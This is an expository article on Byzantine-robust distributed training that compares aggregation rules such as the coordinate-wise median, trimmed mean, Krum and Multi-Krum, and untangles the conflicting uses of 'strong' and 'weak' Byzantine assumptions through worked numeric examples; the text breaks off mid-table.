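# Strong and weak Byzantine assumptions in distributed learning

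## Distributed training when some workers send wrong gradients

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of how to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them return wrong results. Training is distributed because large models need more computation than one machine can supply. A central server holds the model, and n workers each compute a suggested change to it, represented as a vector. The server merges the n vectors into a single change and repeats the process many times. Some workers may send wrong vectors because an attacker controls them or because they have malfunctioned, and the server cannot identify which ones. Most research in the field concerns how the server should merge the n vectors when up to f of them could be arbitrary.

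### One training step

A model's parameters are d numbers that form a vector x. A loss function measures how badly the model fits the data, and training searches for an x with a low loss. The gradient of the loss at x is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over a whole data set at every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent uses a noisy estimate from a random sample of the data (a mini-batch).

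With a server and n workers, one step t goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all workers.
2. Each worker i draws a sample from its own data, computes the gradient Vᵢ of the loss at xₜ on that sample, and sends Vᵢ back.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n vectors into one.
4. The server updates the model: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γₜ is the step size.

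Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set up the problem this way. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use the same loop but let each worker optionally send a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. For simplicity, the setup assumes that the server never fails and that rounds are synchronous, so when a worker sends nothing, Blanchard and colleagues have the server use a zero vector instead.

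In ordinary training F is the mean of the n vectors.

### The mean of the honest gradients

A gradient is honest if a worker computed and sent it as the protocol prescribes. If the server knew which n − f workers were honest, it would naturally minimise L, the average of their local losses, where each worker's local loss is the average loss on its own data. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the mean of the honest gradients gives the descent direction for L.

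*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) points out that minimising the summed cost of all workers becomes meaningless once some can behave arbitrarily. A reasonable goal is to minimise the summed cost of the honest workers alone. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same goal and judges an aggregation rule by its aggregation error, the distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest workers' inputs.

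Averaging also reduces sampling noise, a benefit that any replacement for it may lose. If each honest gradient carries independent sampling noise of variance at most σ², the mean of n − f of them has noise of variance at most σ²/(n − f). With forty honest workers, that is one fortieth of the variance for a single worker. A rule that returns one worker's vector loses this reduction, even if that worker is honest.

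Honest workers' gradients differ for two reasons. The first is sampling noise, which arises because even workers with the same kind of data draw different mini-batches. Larger batches reduce this noise. Blanchard and colleagues note that the deviation falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. The second reason is that workers may hold different data. If the workers are phones, and one owner writes in Portuguese and another in Finnish, their gradients for a language model will point in different directions however many sentences each phone samples. Early analyses excluded this second source by assuming that all honest workers draw from one distribution. Ruan and colleagues model both sources, using σ² for the noise and separate constants for the differences in data.

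Both effects contribute to the spread among honest workers' vectors, and this spread makes faults hard to recognise. A vector far from the rest may come from a broken machine or from a working one with unusual data.

### Byzantine faults

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes unreliable computers as generals around an enemy city who try to agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. The nationality has no technical meaning. Lamport recalls that the generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians living abroad might object.

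*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a classification of faults in which a component that crashes loses its internal state, one with an omission fault fails to answer some inputs, and one with a timing fault answers too early or too late. A Byzantine fault is arbitrary behaviour, so it includes all of these. In distributed training, this means the server receives some vector in place of an honest gradient, with no assumption about how it was produced.

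Workers can send wrong gradients without malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of their work, lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local data sets as causes alongside attackers. However, the later work on differing data counts a worker with biased data as honest if it computes its gradient correctly, because it has followed the protocol. Instead of biased data, Allouah and colleagues list poisoned data, meaning data that someone has tampered with, along with software or hardware bugs and malicious players. Accidents alone would justify some concern, since the chance that some machine malfunctions grows with the number of machines, and Google reportedly used 16,000 processors to train an image classifier as early as 2012.

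Although many faults are accidents, theorists usually analyse the worst case, in which the faulty workers know the aggregation rule, see what every other worker sends, and coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) justifies this strong assumption with the usual argument that a method able to withstand such workers will also withstand less harmful ones. This argument only concerns guarantees, and the safest method in the worst case may not be the most accurate when faults are mild.

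Distributed systems commonly mask faults by replication, in which several machines perform the same operation. Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways of doing this in training and reject both. The first is to have all machines compute on the same sample, which makes their results comparable, but each machine then repeats the heavy computation that distribution was supposed to divide. The second is to have the machines agree only on which update to apply, but then they cannot tell whether anyone computed that update correctly on real data. The server therefore has to rely on its choice of F to handle the n vectors it receives.

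### Why averaging fails

Let U be any vector whatever, and let worker n be the only faulty one. It sends

Vₙ = n·U − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁).

If one of n workers sends n·U minus the sum of the other workers' gradients, the mean of all n vectors is U. For example, if a model has a single parameter and nine of ten workers send honest gradients equal to 1, the tenth can send −19 to make the mean (9 − 19)/10 = −1. The model then takes a step of the correct size in the opposite direction.

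Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single faulty worker can also force the output to be U under any rule of the form λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ with fixed non-zero weights, even unequal ones. If worker n is faulty, it sends U/λₙ minus the sum of (λᵢ/λₙ)·Vᵢ over the other workers, which cancels their contributions and leaves U. Setting λₙ to zero would prevent this, but only if the faulty worker were already identified.

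A worker needs to know the other gradients to make the mean exactly equal a chosen vector U, but it can do damage without that knowledge or any intent. If a hardware fault turns a 1 into 100,000,000 in one worker's gradient, the mean of fifty gradients shifts by about two million.

A robust rule must therefore be non-linear, meaning that a vector's influence depends on the other vectors, but non-linearity is not sufficient. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a rule that returns whichever received vector has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule will not choose a remote vector sent by a single faulty worker, but two faulty workers can defeat it together. Suppose eight of ten workers are honest and send gradients very close to 0, one faulty worker sends a huge number M, and the other sends M/9, which is the mean of the ten numbers. The sum of squared distances from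 M/9 is about 0.89·M², while from an honest gradient it is about 1.01·M². The server therefore picks M/9, which the attackers can make as large as they like by increasing M. The attack works because M, though never selected itself, pulls the mean of the vectors away from the honest gradients to M/9.

### The breakdown point and the limit of one half

Statisticians measure this kind of failure with the breakdown point, which goes back to Frank Hampel's work of the late 1960s. It is the smallest share k/n for which replacing k of n sound inputs with arbitrary values can move the output arbitrarily far from its original value. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, since one bad input is enough. The rule in the last example has a breakdown point of 2/n. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the value for the median of n numbers as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding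 down. This is 5/10 for ten inputs and 6/11 for eleven.

They also show that no translation equivariant rule can do better than the median in this respect. A rule is translation equivariant if shifting every input by the same amount shifts the output by that amount too. The corresponding limit in distributed learning is that f must be smaller than n/2. This limit applies to training algorithms in general, and Allouah and colleagues state it as a condition for any guarantee.

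When half the workers are faulty, no deterministic aggregation rule can guarantee a bounded error. Suppose there are n = 10 workers, of which f = 5 are faulty. Workers 1 to 5 all send a vector a, and workers 6 to 10 all send a different vector b. The honest mean is a if the first five workers are honest and b if the last five are. The server receives the same ten vectors in both cases, so a deterministic rule gives the same output. In at least one case, the error is therefore at least half the distance between a and b, and nothing limits that distance. With f = 4, the symmetry disappears. If the honest workers all sent the same vector, at least six of the ten vectors would be identical, and the faulty workers would be too few to form another group of that size.

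The limit on faulty workers depends on whether workers communicate through a reliable server or directly with each other. In the generals' problem there is no trusted centre, and a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Lamport and colleagues show that agreement by oral messages then requires more than two thirds of the generals to be loyal. A reliable server removes this difficulty because each worker sends one vector to one recipient. Without the server, the stricter condition applies again, and Liu and colleagues note that workers connected only to each other can simulate the server's algorithm if f is below n/3.

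If the server has a trustworthy data set of its own, it can use that data to score the incoming gradients, and the symmetry between a and b no longer limits it. Ruan and colleagues set such methods aside because, they argue, clean data is often unavailable. They call a server that has only the n vectors "blind".

The number f is an upper bound on how many workers are faulty, set in advance rather than counted by the server. Liu and colleagues observe that the server cannot in general distinguish exactly f faulty workers from fewer.

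### Where the faulty gradients lie

A breakdown point of one half guarantees that a minority of workers cannot push the output arbitrarily far, but the output may still be too far from the honest mean for training to succeed. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a breakdown point of one half for both the median and Krum, a rule that selects one vector with close neighbours. In the paper's simulation with fifty workers, training under either rule stopped converging when about eighteen workers sent reversed gradients, well below the twenty-five that make up half.

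In a small example, seven workers send gradients for a single parameter, and two of them are faulty. The five honest gradients are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, so the honest mean is 1.0. We compare the plain mean of all seven gradients with a rule that drops the two values farthest from the median and averages the other five.

| Output of the rule (honest mean: 1.00) | Both faulty workers send −50 | Both faulty workers send 0.6 |
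|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −13.57 | 0.89 |
| Drop the two farthest from the median, then average | 1.00 | 0.72 |

In both columns, n is 7 and f is 2. When the faulty values are far from the honest ones, the second rule removes them and recovers the honest mean exactly, while the plain mean is useless. The second rule does worse than the plain mean when the faulty values equal an honest one, because it removes two honest values, 1.2 and 1.4, and keeps both faulty ones.

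Wu and colleagues report the same pattern among the robust rules themselves. Some reach good accuracy when the faulty gradients lie far from the honest ones and poor accuracy when they are mixed in, while others show the reverse. The number f limits how many vectors may be wrong but not where they lie, so the designer of an aggregation rule has to assume something about their position. The questions are which assumption to make, how much worse the rule performs when it is false, and whether one rule can do well under both assumptions.

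## What the strong and the weak assumption say

Wu and colleagues distinguish two assumptions about where faulty gradients lie. Under the strong assumption, every faulty gradient lies farther from the median than every honest one. The weak assumption limits only the number of faulty workers. These workers may imitate correct workers, so their gradients can lie among the honest ones.

The strong assumption makes the defender's task easier. It is called strong because it excludes a lot, including hidden faults, which are the hardest to handle. If it holds and the server knows f, the n − f vectors nearest the median are exactly the honest gradients. The server can then average them with zero aggregation error, as in the seven-worker example when both faulty workers sent −50. No rule can guarantee this under the weak assumption, because the vectors nearest the median may include faulty ones.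 The weak assumption allows everything the strong one does, so any guarantee that holds under the weak assumption also holds under the strong one.

### The definitions

Wu and colleagues state the weak assumption in their Definition 7 and the strong one in Definition 8. Both start from n workers, of which b are Byzantine. Of these, c have crashed and f send malicious vectors, so b = f + c. The other symbols are:

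- V₁, V₂ and so on are the n − b honest gradients. They are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ.
- B₁, B₂ and so on are the f malicious vectors.
- μₖ is the k-th coordinate of μ, which is the average honest value for parameter k.
- gₖ is the median of the values that the server receives for parameter k.
- ε is a small number, which Wu and colleagues call negligible.

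All honest gradients come from one distribution, so they differ only through sampling noise, with no heterogeneity. A normal distribution is also symmetric, so its median equals its mean, which makes the median a natural estimate of μₖ.

Definition 7 has two conditions:

(i) f ≤ ⌈(n − c − 1)/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

(ii) |gₖ − μₖ| ≤ ε, so the median almost equals the honest mean.

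Definition 8 keeps both and adds a third:

(iii) |gₖ − V_far| < |gₖ − B_close|, where V_far is the honest gradient farthest from the median and B_close is the faulty gradient nearest to it.

The rounding in condition (i) looks like a slip. With ten workers and no crashes, it allows f = 5, although f must be smaller than n/2. The proofs in the paper use n > 2f + c, which allows at most f = 4.

Condition (ii) restricts the faulty workers as well as the honest ones. The server takes the median of everything it receives, so faulty workers can move gₖ away from μₖ, and limiting their number is not enough to keep this shift negligible.

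Condition (iii) does not quite make sense as written, since gₖ is a single number and V_far is a vector. We can repair it in two ways. On the whole-vector reading, we combine the medians of all coordinates into one vector and measure each gradient's distance from it. On the coordinate reading, the condition must hold separately for every parameter. Wu and colleagues use the coordinate reading in their proof, where they sort the values of one coordinate by distance from the median and place every honest value before every faulty one. The coordinate reading is far stricter, because even in a model with a million parameters, one faulty value close to the median in a single coordinate violates the condition.

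Wu and colleagues call the two definitions "weak Byzantine resilience" and "strong Byzantine resilience", as if they were properties of an aggregation rule F. However, the three conditions concern only the number of faulty workers, the gradients and the median, not the output of F. Taken literally, even the plain mean is strongly resilient if the inputs satisfy the conditions, although one huge vector ruins it. The definitions describe the faults at least as much as the rule, so they are better read as assumptions about the inputs.

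Wu and colleagues also need an assumption that is not in Definition 7 to prove that training converges in the weak case with their own rule, ParSGD. They assume that the average value of a hidden faulty gradient is μₖ, the same as for an honest one. The proof therefore does not cover a case where twenty of fifty workers all send a value one standard deviation above the honest mean. Each of these workers is well hidden, but they are all wrong in the same direction.

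### How Wu and colleagues label existing methods

Wu and colleagues' first table compares published methods and gives each one a label in a column headed "Assumption":

| Label | Methods |
|---|---|
| Weak assumption | Median, trimmed mean, Zeno, Zeno+, Zeno++, ParSGD |
| Strong assumption | Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, Kardam, Draco, Hogwild!, ByzSGD |

Wu and colleagues base the label for Krum on where they expect it to work well. They think it copes easily with bad gradients far from the correct ones and badly with hidden ones. Krum's inventors, Blanchard and colleagues, did not make the assumption in that label themselves, since their proof allows the faulty vectors to be anything. The table also gives n ≥ 2f + 1 as the number of workers Krum needs, whereas *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) gives n ≥ 2f + 3.

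For some other methods, the label seems to have little to do with where the faults lie. In Draco, several workers compute the same gradients, and the server compares the copies. With enough copies, the server recovers the correct result exactly, wherever the wrong vectors lie. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) say in *AGGREGATHOR* that Draco requires strong assumptions, but they mean that the workers must agree on the order of the data set, which prevents training on private data.

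Wu and colleagues remark that Bulyan's convergence needs strong assumptions, even though El Mhamdi and colleagues designed it against faulty gradients that stay close to the honest ones, which is the problem the weak assumption describes. Next to this remark, Wu and colleagues mention that Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers can be faulty. This requirement limits the number of faulty workers but does not restrict where their gradients lie.

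The label "weak" can also mislead. Zeno scores each worker by the size of its update and the update's estimated effect on the loss. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, note that Zeno needs strict assumptions about the loss function's smoothness and the gradients' variance. In return, it can tolerate a faulty majority. The column mixes assumptions about position with assumptions about the number of workers, the data and the loss, so a method's label alone does not show which kind it needs.

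### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply when the faulty gradients are either extremely large or copies of honest ones. Many faulty gradients are neither, and some of Wu and colleagues' tests are harder to classify than they seem.

In one test, faulty workers send random normal noise with a mean of −100,000,000. Wu and colleagues used standard deviations of at most 200, so every faulty value is far below every honest one. Condition (iii) holds on both readings, and this is the standard example of the strong case. Condition (ii) is more doubtful. If twenty of fifty workers send such noise, the median of all fifty values falls between the fifth and sixth smallest of the thirty honest ones. For normally distributed gradients, that is about one standard deviation below the honest mean. Whether this is negligible depends on the honest spread, so even the clearest example of the strong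 case may fail condition (ii), which is part of Definition 8.

Wu and colleagues also test noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 200, and describe the faulty workers as pretending to be correct. This variance gives a standard deviation of about 14, although elsewhere in the paper 200 is the standard deviation. Whether such noise is hidden depends on the size of honest gradients, whose coordinates are often small fractions of 1. Suppose the model has a million parameters and the honest values for each parameter lie within 0.05 of the median. Then an honest gradient is at most 50 away from the vector of medians and a faulty one is about 14,000 away, so the strong assumption holds easily on the whole-vector reading.

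On the coordinate reading, however, the strong assumption fails, though only because some faulty values land near zero by chance in a small share of the coordinates. A random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 14 has about a 0.3% chance of landing within 0.05 of zero. With twenty faulty workers, at least one does so in about 5.5% of the coordinates, or some 55,000 out of a million. Condition (ii) causes less trouble here than in the previous test, because the noise falls on both sides of the median and hardly moves it.

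Reversed gradients can satisfy the strong assumption early in training and only the weak one later. Wu and colleagues simulate what they call a bit-flipping attack by having each faulty worker compute the true gradient and send its negative, possibly multiplied by a constant. Consider one parameter for which the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1. Early in training, the true gradient might be 10. Honest values then lie around 10 and reversed values around −10, so the two groups are clearly separate and the strong assumption holds. Near the end, the true gradient might be 0.1. The honest and reversed values then lie around 0.1 and −0.1, and the noise is so much larger than this gap that the two groups overlap almost completely. Only the weak assumption holds, although the faulty workers have not changed their behavior. A rule chosen for the strong case could therefore suit the start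 of a run but not the end.

A vector can also be ordinary in each coordinate but unusual as a whole. If there are again a million parameters, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each, an honest gradient lies about √1,000,000 = 1,000 from the honest mean, by Pythagoras' theorem. With so many coordinates, this distance hardly varies between workers. If one faulty worker sends a vector two standard deviations above the mean in every coordinate, that vector is 2,000 from the mean, about twice as far as any honest gradient. But its individual values do not stand out, because with forty honest workers, at least one is even farther from the mean in about 84% of the coordinates. The strong assumption therefore holds if it is about whole vectors, but fails if it is about individual coordinates.

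A faulty vector can also be close to the honest mean overall but far off in one coordinate. Suppose it equals the honest mean except that one coordinate is 900 too large. It is then 900 from the mean, closer than every honest gradient, even though that coordinate is off by 900 standard deviations. As El Mhamdi and colleagues point out, the distance between two vectors with many coordinates does not show whether they differ a little in every coordinate or a lot in one. Rules that compare whole vectors therefore have trouble with this case, while rules that look at one coordinate at a time have trouble with the previous one.

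The number of faults depends on whether we count workers or coordinates. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, distinguishes "classic" faults, in which all wrong values come from the same workers, from "dimensional" faults, in which different workers may be wrong in different coordinates. Suppose a model has ten parameters and each of ten workers sends one wrong value, each for a different parameter. All ten workers are faulty, so f = n. A rule that returns one of the received vectors, such as Krum, must return a vector with a wrong value, and Xie and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can withstand dimensional faults. But nine of the ten values for each parameter are correct, so the coordinate-wise median tolerates these faults.

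### Weak and strong as levels of guarantee

Other researchers use "strong" and "weak" differently, often with the opposite meaning. In work from the group that invented Krum, the words describe how much an aggregation rule guarantees, and the faulty gradients can take any value.

Their usual starting point is a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced. Let the honest gradients be independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient, ∇L. Let up to f workers send any vectors whatever, including vectors that depend on the honest ones. For an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90°, a rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it satisfies two conditions:

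1. ⟨E F, ∇L⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖∇L‖² > 0.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the moments of an honest gradient's length, where the powers in each product add up to r.

E F is the average output of the rule over the random samples that honest workers draw. The average is not taken over the behaviour of the faulty workers, which may be as harmful as possible. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. If α is 30°, for example, sin α is 0.5, so the component of the average output along the true gradient must be at least half as long as the true gradient. The second condition prevents the output from occasionally being so large that it disrupts training. Together with standard assumptions about the loss and the step sizes, the two conditions make the gradient converge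 to zero.

The first condition limits only the component of the average output along ∇L, so the output could also have a large sideways component. The condition therefore does not quite ensure that the average output stays inside a cone of angle α around the true gradient, although *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) describes it that way. Blanchard and colleagues prove the stronger result that Krum's average output lies in a ball around ∇L with radius η(n, f) · √d · σ, where σ is the noise per coordinate and η is a number that depends on n and f. If that radius is smaller than ‖∇L‖, the ball fits inside such a cone.

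For fifty workers with ten faults, the formula in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives η ≈ 19.6, so this requirement means the true gradient must be about twenty times as long as the typical error of one honest gradient. As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks but the noise usually does not, so Krum's guarantee stops applying well before reversed gradients become hard to tell from honest ones.

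El Mhamdi and colleagues argued in 2018 that convergence is too little to ask for. The loss of a neural network has many points with zero gradient, some of them much worse than others, and an attacker can steer training towards a bad one. Damaskinos and colleagues therefore define two levels of resilience, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues later state formally:

- A rule is weakly resilient if the model's parameters converge to a point where the gradient is zero, despite f Byzantine workers.
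- A rule is strongly resilient if it is weakly resilient and, in every coordinate, the expected distance between its output and some honest gradient is at most of order 1/√d.

(α, f)-resilience is sufficient but not necessary for weak resilience. Damaskinos and colleagues classify Multi-Krum as weakly resilient, and Bulyan and Draco as strongly resilient. Wu and colleagues' table lists all three under "strong assumption", so a reader who confuses a strong assumption with strong resilience would conclude that Multi-Krum offers as much protection as Bulyan.

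El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider weak resilience good enough against attackers whose computing resources are comparable to the server's. They estimate that, with a hundred workers and a billion parameters, finding a harmful vector that a weakly resilient rule would still accept would take about 10²⁰ operations per training step. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the attacker collects every honest gradient and solves a regression problem to a precision of one part in a billion. In their 2018 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues had noted that an attacker may not need the other workers' gradients, because it can estimate the true gradient from its own data.

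### Weak and strong aggregators, attackers and attacks

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, apply the words to aggregation rules according to how large their error can become. They use a bound of the form

aggregation error ≤ β · √‖Σ_S‖₂,

where Σ_S is the covariance matrix of the honest vectors and ‖Σ_S‖₂ is their variance in the direction in which they vary most. For a weak aggregator, β grows roughly with √d, and for a strong one it stays roughly constant. Lee and colleagues consider models with more than 2³⁰ parameters, for which √d is over 32,000. In their classification, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all received vectors) are weak. Methods that repeatedly filter out vectors along the direction of greatest variance are strong. The median is thus "weak" for both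 Wu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, but for the former this is closer to a compliment, since it means that the median does not depend on faults being far away.

Konstantinidis and colleagues call attackers weak or strong depending on what they know and how well they can cooperate. In their system, the server owns the data, divides each batch into small pieces called files and gives every file to several workers so it can compare their answers. In the weakest attack, faulty workers act independently and falsify every file they receive. In the strongest, the faulty workers know which worker has which file and how the server detects cheating, they coordinate perfectly, and the set of faulty workers may change at each step. In an intermediate attack, a random set of workers stays faulty for some time and falsifies a file only when most of the workers who received it belong to that set.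 The researchers point out that several earlier studies considered only the weak attack.

An attacker's strength in this sense does not determine where its gradients lie. Someone with no knowledge of the system can send −100,000,000 in every coordinate, and this weak attack fits the strong assumption. A well-informed attacker can compute where the honest gradients are and send gradients that lie among them, but can also send huge ones. Damaskinos and colleagues use "weak" in a similar way for corrupted data and lost network packets, which require no attacker.

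In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) call label poisoning a weak but practical attack. Their example is a spam filter trained on users' email, where hostile users mark spam as legitimate. In their definition, any share of a poisoned worker's labels may be wrong, but the worker follows the training protocol exactly, so it computes a real gradient on bad data and cannot send an arbitrary vector.

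This allows Peng and colleagues to assume that a poisoned worker's gradient, before sampling noise, is never more than some distance A from the average honest gradient. No such A exists for Byzantine workers in general. This assumption is mathematically stronger than the usual one, and it makes the attack weaker because it limits what poisoned workers can send. However, the limit alone does not determine whether poisoned gradients are hidden among honest ones. Peng and colleagues write ξ for the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, again without sampling noise. If A is smaller than ξ, poisoned gradients can be closer to the average than some honest ones, as in Wu and colleagues' weak case. If A is much larger than ξ, they may lie far outside the honest group or still within it.

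Wu and colleagues use "weak" for the problem that is harder for the defender, while in the other four uses the harder problem is the "strong" one or the worst case.

| What the words describe | Weak | Strong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the faulty gradients | They may lie among the honest ones | All lie farther from the median than every honest one | Wu and colleagues |
| Guarantee of a rule | Training converges to a point with zero gradient | The output also stays close to some honest gradient in each coordinate | Damaskinos and colleagues |
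| Error bound of an aggregator | Grows roughly with √d | Roughly independent of d | Lee and colleagues |
| Power of an attacker | Faulty workers act independently | Faulty workers know the defence and coordinate | Konstantinidis and colleagues |
| Kind of attack | Wrong labels, but correct computation | Arbitrary vectors, called "worst-case" | Peng and colleagues |

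## How the main rules behave under each assumption

The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the mean around the median combine gradients one coordinate at a time. The geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum compare whole gradient vectors. With any of these six rules, a minority of faulty workers can move the output only a limited distance.

### One coordinate at a time

A model with d parameters gives the server d separate lists of n numbers. To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server

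1. sorts the n values it received for one parameter,
2. takes the middle value, or the average of the middle two if n is even, and
3. does the same for every other parameter and joins the d results into one vector.

The coordinate-wise median need not be a vector that any worker sent. If three workers send (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), their median is (1, 1). Wu and colleagues describe both Krum and the median as searching for one best vector among the n, but only Krum does this.

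The trimmed mean uses more of the data. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse training with both the median and the trimmed mean. For the trimmed mean, the server chooses a number b and then, for each parameter,

1. sorts the n values,
2. drops the b smallest and the b largest, and
3. averages the remaining n − 2b.

The number b should be at least f, because all the faulty values may be at the same end, and it must be smaller than n/2, or nothing remains to average. Suppose b is at least f and a faulty value survives. At most f − 1 of the values dropped at each end can then be faulty, so the server must have dropped at least one honest value at each end. The surviving faulty value therefore lies between two honest values, or equals one of them, so it can bias the average but cannot take it outside the honest range.

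The price is that the server drops 2b values to remove at most f faulty ones. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* introduced the mean around the median to keep more of them. For each parameter, the server

1. computes the median,
2. keeps the n − f values nearest to it, including the median itself, and
3. averages those n − f values.

With fifty workers and twenty faults, the mean around the median averages thirty values, while the trimmed mean averages ten. In the earlier seven-worker example, the mean around the median recovered the honest mean when the faults were distant, but it kept the hidden faults.

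### Comparing whole vectors

The geometric median is the point z that minimises ‖z − V₁‖ + … + ‖z − Vₙ‖, whereas the mean minimises the sum of the squares of these distances. If we picture each vector as pulling z towards itself, the pull in the mean grows with distance, so one remote vector can outweigh all the others. In the geometric median, every vector pulls with the same strength at any distance, so a minority cannot drag z arbitrarily far. There is no general formula for the geometric median, so in practice the server starts from a guess and refines it until it is accurate enough.

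Krum returns one of the received vectors. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. They arrived at it from a simpler idea, which is to examine every subset of n − f vectors and choose the one with the smallest diameter, meaning the smallest maximum distance between two of its members. This works well against remote faults, but with fifty workers and twenty faults there are about 47 trillion subsets to examine. Krum looks for a tight group without listing all the subsets:

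1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors and adds up the squared distances to them. The sum is that vector's score.
3. It returns the vector with the lowest score. If several vectors tie, it returns the one from the worker with the smallest identifier.

The number of neighbours matters because f faulty workers can all send the same vector, so that each copy has f − 1 others at distance zero. Krum counts n − f − 2 neighbours, which is at least f + 1 if n is at least 2f + 3, as its proof requires. At least two of a faulty vector's counted neighbours must then be honest, so a faulty vector far from the honest ones has a very large score. With seven workers and three faults, however, Krum would count only two neighbours. If the three faulty workers all sent −50, each of their vectors would have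 a score of zero, and Krum would return −50.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by counting n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2. Every faulty vector then has at least one honest neighbour whenever f is below n/2. Allouah and colleagues use the same variant.

Krum keeps one worker's vector and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages m vectors, and Blanchard and colleagues suggest two ways to choose them. In the first, the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector from the list and repeats until it has m vectors. This multiplies the computation by m, and their proof requires n − m to exceed 2f + 2. In the second, the server computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Later papers usually mean this faster version when they refer to Multi-Krum, but Blanchard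 and colleagues left open whether it is resilient. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give what they call the first proof that it is robust, although Farhadkhani and colleagues had already bounded the error of their own variant in a less strict sense.

Implementations differ in the choice of m. Bareilles and colleagues favour m = n − f, the minimum number of fault-free vectors. Calicarpa's software documentation page, *Krum / Multi-Krum*, gives n − f − 2 as the default. This difference can change the result considerably, so a description of an experiment that used Multi-Krum is incomplete without m.

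The table gives each rule's condition on the number of faults and the approximate amount of computation it needs per training step. O(nd) means the computation grows in proportion to n times d, and ε is the relative error the server accepts in the geometric median.

| Rule | Condition | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | O(nd) on average |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ b < n/2 | O(nd log n) with sorting |
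| Mean around the median | f < n/2 | O(nd) on average |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | O(nd log³(1/ε)) |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | O(n²(d + log n)) |
| Multi-Krum, scored once | n ≥ 2f + 3 and m ≤ n − f | O(n²(d + log n)) |

Krum and Multi-Krum require more computation than the median because they need the distance between every pair of vectors. Fifty workers form 1,225 pairs, so for a model with a billion parameters the server has to subtract about 1.2 trillion pairs of numbers at every step. For the median, the server only has to find the middle of a billion lists of fifty numbers.

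### Nine gradients, three of them faulty

Suppose nine workers train a model with one parameter, and three of them are faulty. Krum's condition requires at least nine workers when three are faulty. The six honest workers send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, so the honest mean is 1.0.

- In case A, all three faulty workers send −50. The strong assumption holds, because every fault is much farther from the median than any honest value.
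- In case B, all three send 0.6, the same value as one honest worker. The faults are now among the honest values, and only the limit on their number remains.

In case A, the sorted list is −50, −50, −50, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4. The average is (6 − 150)/9 = −16, and the median is the fifth value, 0.8. With b = 3, the trimmed mean drops the three faults and the three largest honest values, which leaves (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.767. The mean around the median keeps the six values nearest to 0.8, which are the six honest ones, and gives exactly 1.0.

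Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours. The four nearest to 0.9 are 0.8, 1.1, 0.6 and 1.2, at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.23. A fault at −50 is at distance zero from the other two faults, but its other two neighbours are 0.6 and 0.8, so its score is 50.6² + 50.8² = 5,141.

| Value sent | Krum score in case A | Krum score in case B |
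|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.74 | 0.04 |
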